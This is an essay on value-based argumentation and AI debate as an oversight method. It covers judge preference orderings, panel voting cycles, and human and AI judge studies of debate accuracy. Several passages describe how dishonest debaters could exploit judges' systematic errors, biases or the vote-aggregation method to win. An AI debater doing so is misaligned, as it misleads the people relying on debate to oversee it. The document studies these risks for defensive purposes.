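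In one of their examples, no ordering of values fits the judge's decisions, but only because the ordering has to be complete. A attacks B, B attacks C, and A also attacks C. The judge upholds A's attack on B and B's attack on C, but dismisses A's attack on C. Her decisions are consistent if she ranks C's value above A's and leaves B's unranked. No complete ordering explains them, even with ties, because upholding the first two attacks would put A's value at least as high as C's. A hospital that assumes complete orderings would therefore leave her out of its set of possible judges, and asking her more questions would not help if she has no view on how B's value ranks.

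Passing the test is weak evidence in a small dispute. The ward dispute has four attacks, so there are 16 ways to uphold or dismiss them, and an admissible judge could produce four of these. A judge who tossed a coin for each attack would therefore pass a quarter of the time. A judge with a consistent false belief can pass every time.

### Arguing about the ordering itself

The debaters could argue about the judge's preferences instead of asking her for them. Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* with two people discussing the weather. One expects a dry day because the BBC forecast sunshine, and the other expects rain because CNN forecast it. The first says that the BBC is more trustworthy. The second replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. Because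 of this last argument, the preference for CNN prevails, and so does the forecast of rain.

For value orderings, they arrange the arguments in three layers:

- Ordinary arguments, such as the one for ward cameras.
- Preferences between two values, which attack other attacks and their own opposites, as in Modgil's earlier framework.
- Complete orderings, each of which protects the preferences it contains from their opposites.

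They then turn everything into one of Dung's plain frameworks. An attack by X on Y becomes a chain of three attacks. X attacks the statement "X is not accepted", which attacks the statement "X defeats Y", which attacks Y. A preference for Y's value then only has to attack "X defeats Y".

Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that this translation is sound and complete. An original argument belongs to at least one preferred extension of the layered framework exactly when it belongs to at least one preferred extension of the plain framework, and the same is true for all preferred extensions. If the top layer contains every complete ordering, an argument in at least one extension is accepted by at least one judge, and an argument in all of them is accepted by every judge. Any method for plain frameworks can then be used to check a some-judge or every-judge guarantee. However, the translation adds an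 argument for each ordering, which is impractical unless there are only a few values.

Leaving out the top layer would save most of this cost, and Modgil and Bench-Capon do so in their sample dialogues, which involve only two values. With three values it can go wrong. Suppose the ward is choosing its night routine:

- f (health): a nurse should check each patient in person every hour.
- g (privacy): patients should keep their curtains closed.
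- h (money): one nurse should watch the whole ward from a desk.

Argument f attacks g because the nurse would have to open the curtains, g attacks h because she couldn't see the beds, and h attacks f because she couldn't leave the desk. A debater could defend all three by ranking privacy above health, money above privacy, and health above money. No two of these preferences are direct opposites, so without the top layer nothing rules out the cycle. No judge accepts all three arguments. This objection is an inference, and the remedy is the same check for cycles that the earlier dialogues need.

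Their approach does solve a problem with those dialogues. In the earlier cycle of p, q and r, a proponent who could not name a preference had no way to defend r, although both possible judges accept it. In the layered dialogue, the opponent attacks r with q, and the proponent claims that r's value ranks higher than q's. The opponent can respond only by claiming the opposite. The proponent then withdraws the preference and defends r with p. The opponent would need r's attack on p to succeed, but has just committed to a ranking under which it fails. The proponent therefore wins without committing to any preference. Modgil and Bench-Capon describe this game only informally, and their theorem is about the translation.

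A debate about preferences can confuse evidence of what the judge prefers with reasons for her to change her preferences. "She turned down an offer for the recordings last year" is evidence, while "Patients on the ward are too ill to consent" is a reason for her to care more about privacy. If the second argument persuades her, the debate has changed her preferences as well as revealing them, and the hospital should update its record of them before relying on a guarantee.

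### Voting on values

If a panel of judges votes so that no one has to learn their individual rankings, the majority's preferences can form a cycle that matches no possible judge. Suppose the hospital appoints three judges, whose rankings are health, privacy, money; privacy, money, health; and money, health, privacy. By two votes to one, they rank health above privacy, privacy above money, and money above health.

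For the cameras this does no harm, because no attack in that dispute compares money with health. The night routine is different:

| | f: hourly checks | g: closed curtains | h: one nurse at a desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, P, M | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| P, M, H | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| M, H, P | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Majority vote on each argument | accepts | accepts | accepts |
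| Majority vote on each pair of values | rejects | rejects | rejects |

If the judges vote on the arguments, the panel accepts all three, although no single judge accepts more than two. If they vote on the values, every attack succeeds and the panel can't defend any of the arguments. A debater who knows how the hospital combines the votes can choose claims to suit the method.

When reports are rationalisable, Airiau and colleagues suggest combining the value orderings and applying the result to the shared framework. They mention the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ordering with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the members of the group. The rule always returns a proper ordering, but for these three judges, their own rankings tie with four disagreements each, so breaking the tie means choosing one judge's values for everybody.

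The test for a single judge would detect the problem with the panel if it required a strict ordering. If it allowed ties, the panel would pass, because a judge who ranked all three values equally would also uphold every attack. The hospital might then conclude that its panel had no preferences, when all three members have firm ones.

### When unanimity is enough

The same three judges are very useful if the hospital requires them to agree. In the original ward dispute, each of the six possible judges would accept the same set of arguments as one of these three. So the only argument all three accept, the one about the cost of night staff, is also the only one all six would accept.

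Unanimity supports a guarantee for every admissible judge only when the panel covers those judges in this way, and a panel that covers one dispute may not cover the next. Suppose a debater proposes staffing nights with one nurse to save money. Someone objects that falls would go unnoticed, a matter of health. The reply is that bed sensors would alert the nurse, which also promotes health. Someone then objects that the sensors record when patients get up, a matter of privacy.

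All three judges accept the proposal. Two of them rank health above privacy, so they accept the sensors, and the third cares more about the money than about the falls. But a judge who ranks privacy first, then health, then money would reject the sensors and then reject the proposal because of the falls, and nobody on the panel has that ranking. Finding out whether such a judge exists is the coNP-complete problem from earlier, so choosing a panel that covers every possibility can be just as hard.

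A random panel gives a weaker, statistical assurance. If one person in ten would reject a claim, seven randomly chosen judges would all accept it 48% of the time. It takes 29 judges to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, a unanimous verdict suggests only that few people would reject the claim, and the actual judge might be one of them.

Agreement among judges can also be a bad sign. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies courts and committees that somebody has captured to get a particular verdict. The captor may force the members to agree, or may pack the panel and let the minority dissent. Dewan argues that the best defence against forced agreement is a rule against convicting on consensus, because a captured bench manufactures consensus. Similarly, if a debater in AI debate has learned that all the judges favour long speeches, the judges could agree on claims unrelated to their values.

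### What panels do for factual accuracy

The main argument for using several judges is that it can reduce error. Irving's 2025 proposal allows for a judge who is systematically wrong on a small fraction of questions, and a group might do better if its members make different mistakes. If seven judges make independent errors, their majority is right 71% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 29% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Questions of value have no correct answer for the majority to approach, so a larger panel only measures more precisely what most people prefer.

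*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites Irving and UK AISI among those who have recommended using several judges. It also reports an argument by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested this idea in five human studies, with 507 participants in total, and a larger set of experiments with AI judges. They measured factual accuracy, not agreement on values.

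The questions covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. People who judged alone improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

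Carro and colleagues recombined individual answers from two of the studies into groups. After the debate, majority voting was right 62.5% of the time, and voting weighted by the judges' confidence 65.3% of the time. Individual answers were already 61.3% correct after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussion among the judges afterwards made little difference to accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

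Weighting judges by confidence makes sense for questions of fact, because the more confident judges were more often right. On a question of value, it would give more influence to the judges who felt most strongly. The hospital might want that, but it would be choosing whose preferences count rather than reducing error.

The AI panels had three or seven members. Some were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models with different personas. Increasing the panel from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any method. In the mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of identical models accuracy fell slightly. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which kind of diversity helped. They also did not test voting in mixed panels.

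The most relevant result for unanimity is that in three-member panels of identical models, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, and 53.8% did when the panel had to reach a consensus. Judges in the majority changed their answers far less often, at 8.2% and 5.1% respectively. Forced consensus also reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Someone checking a guarantee that should hold for every judge needs to see dissenting verdicts, so the hospital should record each judge's verdict before any discussion. This recommendation is an inference from experiments about facts, but pressure to agree seems at least as likely when the dispute is about values.

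### Judges who start with different beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people whose existing beliefs differ sharply. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing for one answer. The study also measured factual accuracy, using labels that experts had checked against scientific papers.

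| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Its advantage over a single adviser was clear for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptical ones the difference could have been due to chance. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to mainstream judges who had started out right. Only 39.5% of these judges kept their correct answer.

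Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges with personas modelled on people with different backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A hospital could use personas to fill gaps in a panel, such as by adding a judge who puts privacy first. But accuracy about COVID-19 does not show that a persona would weigh privacy as a real person with those values would. Testing this would require comparing the persona's verdicts with those of real people on questions of value.

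The two groups in this study disagreed about matters that evidence could settle, and both gave more correct answers after the debates. This suggests a rough way to separate factual disagreement from differences in values. The hospital could first hold a debate about how often patients fall and who would see the recordings. If the judges then agree on those facts but still disagree about the cameras, they probably differ in values, and it would make sense to ask them next to compare health with privacy.
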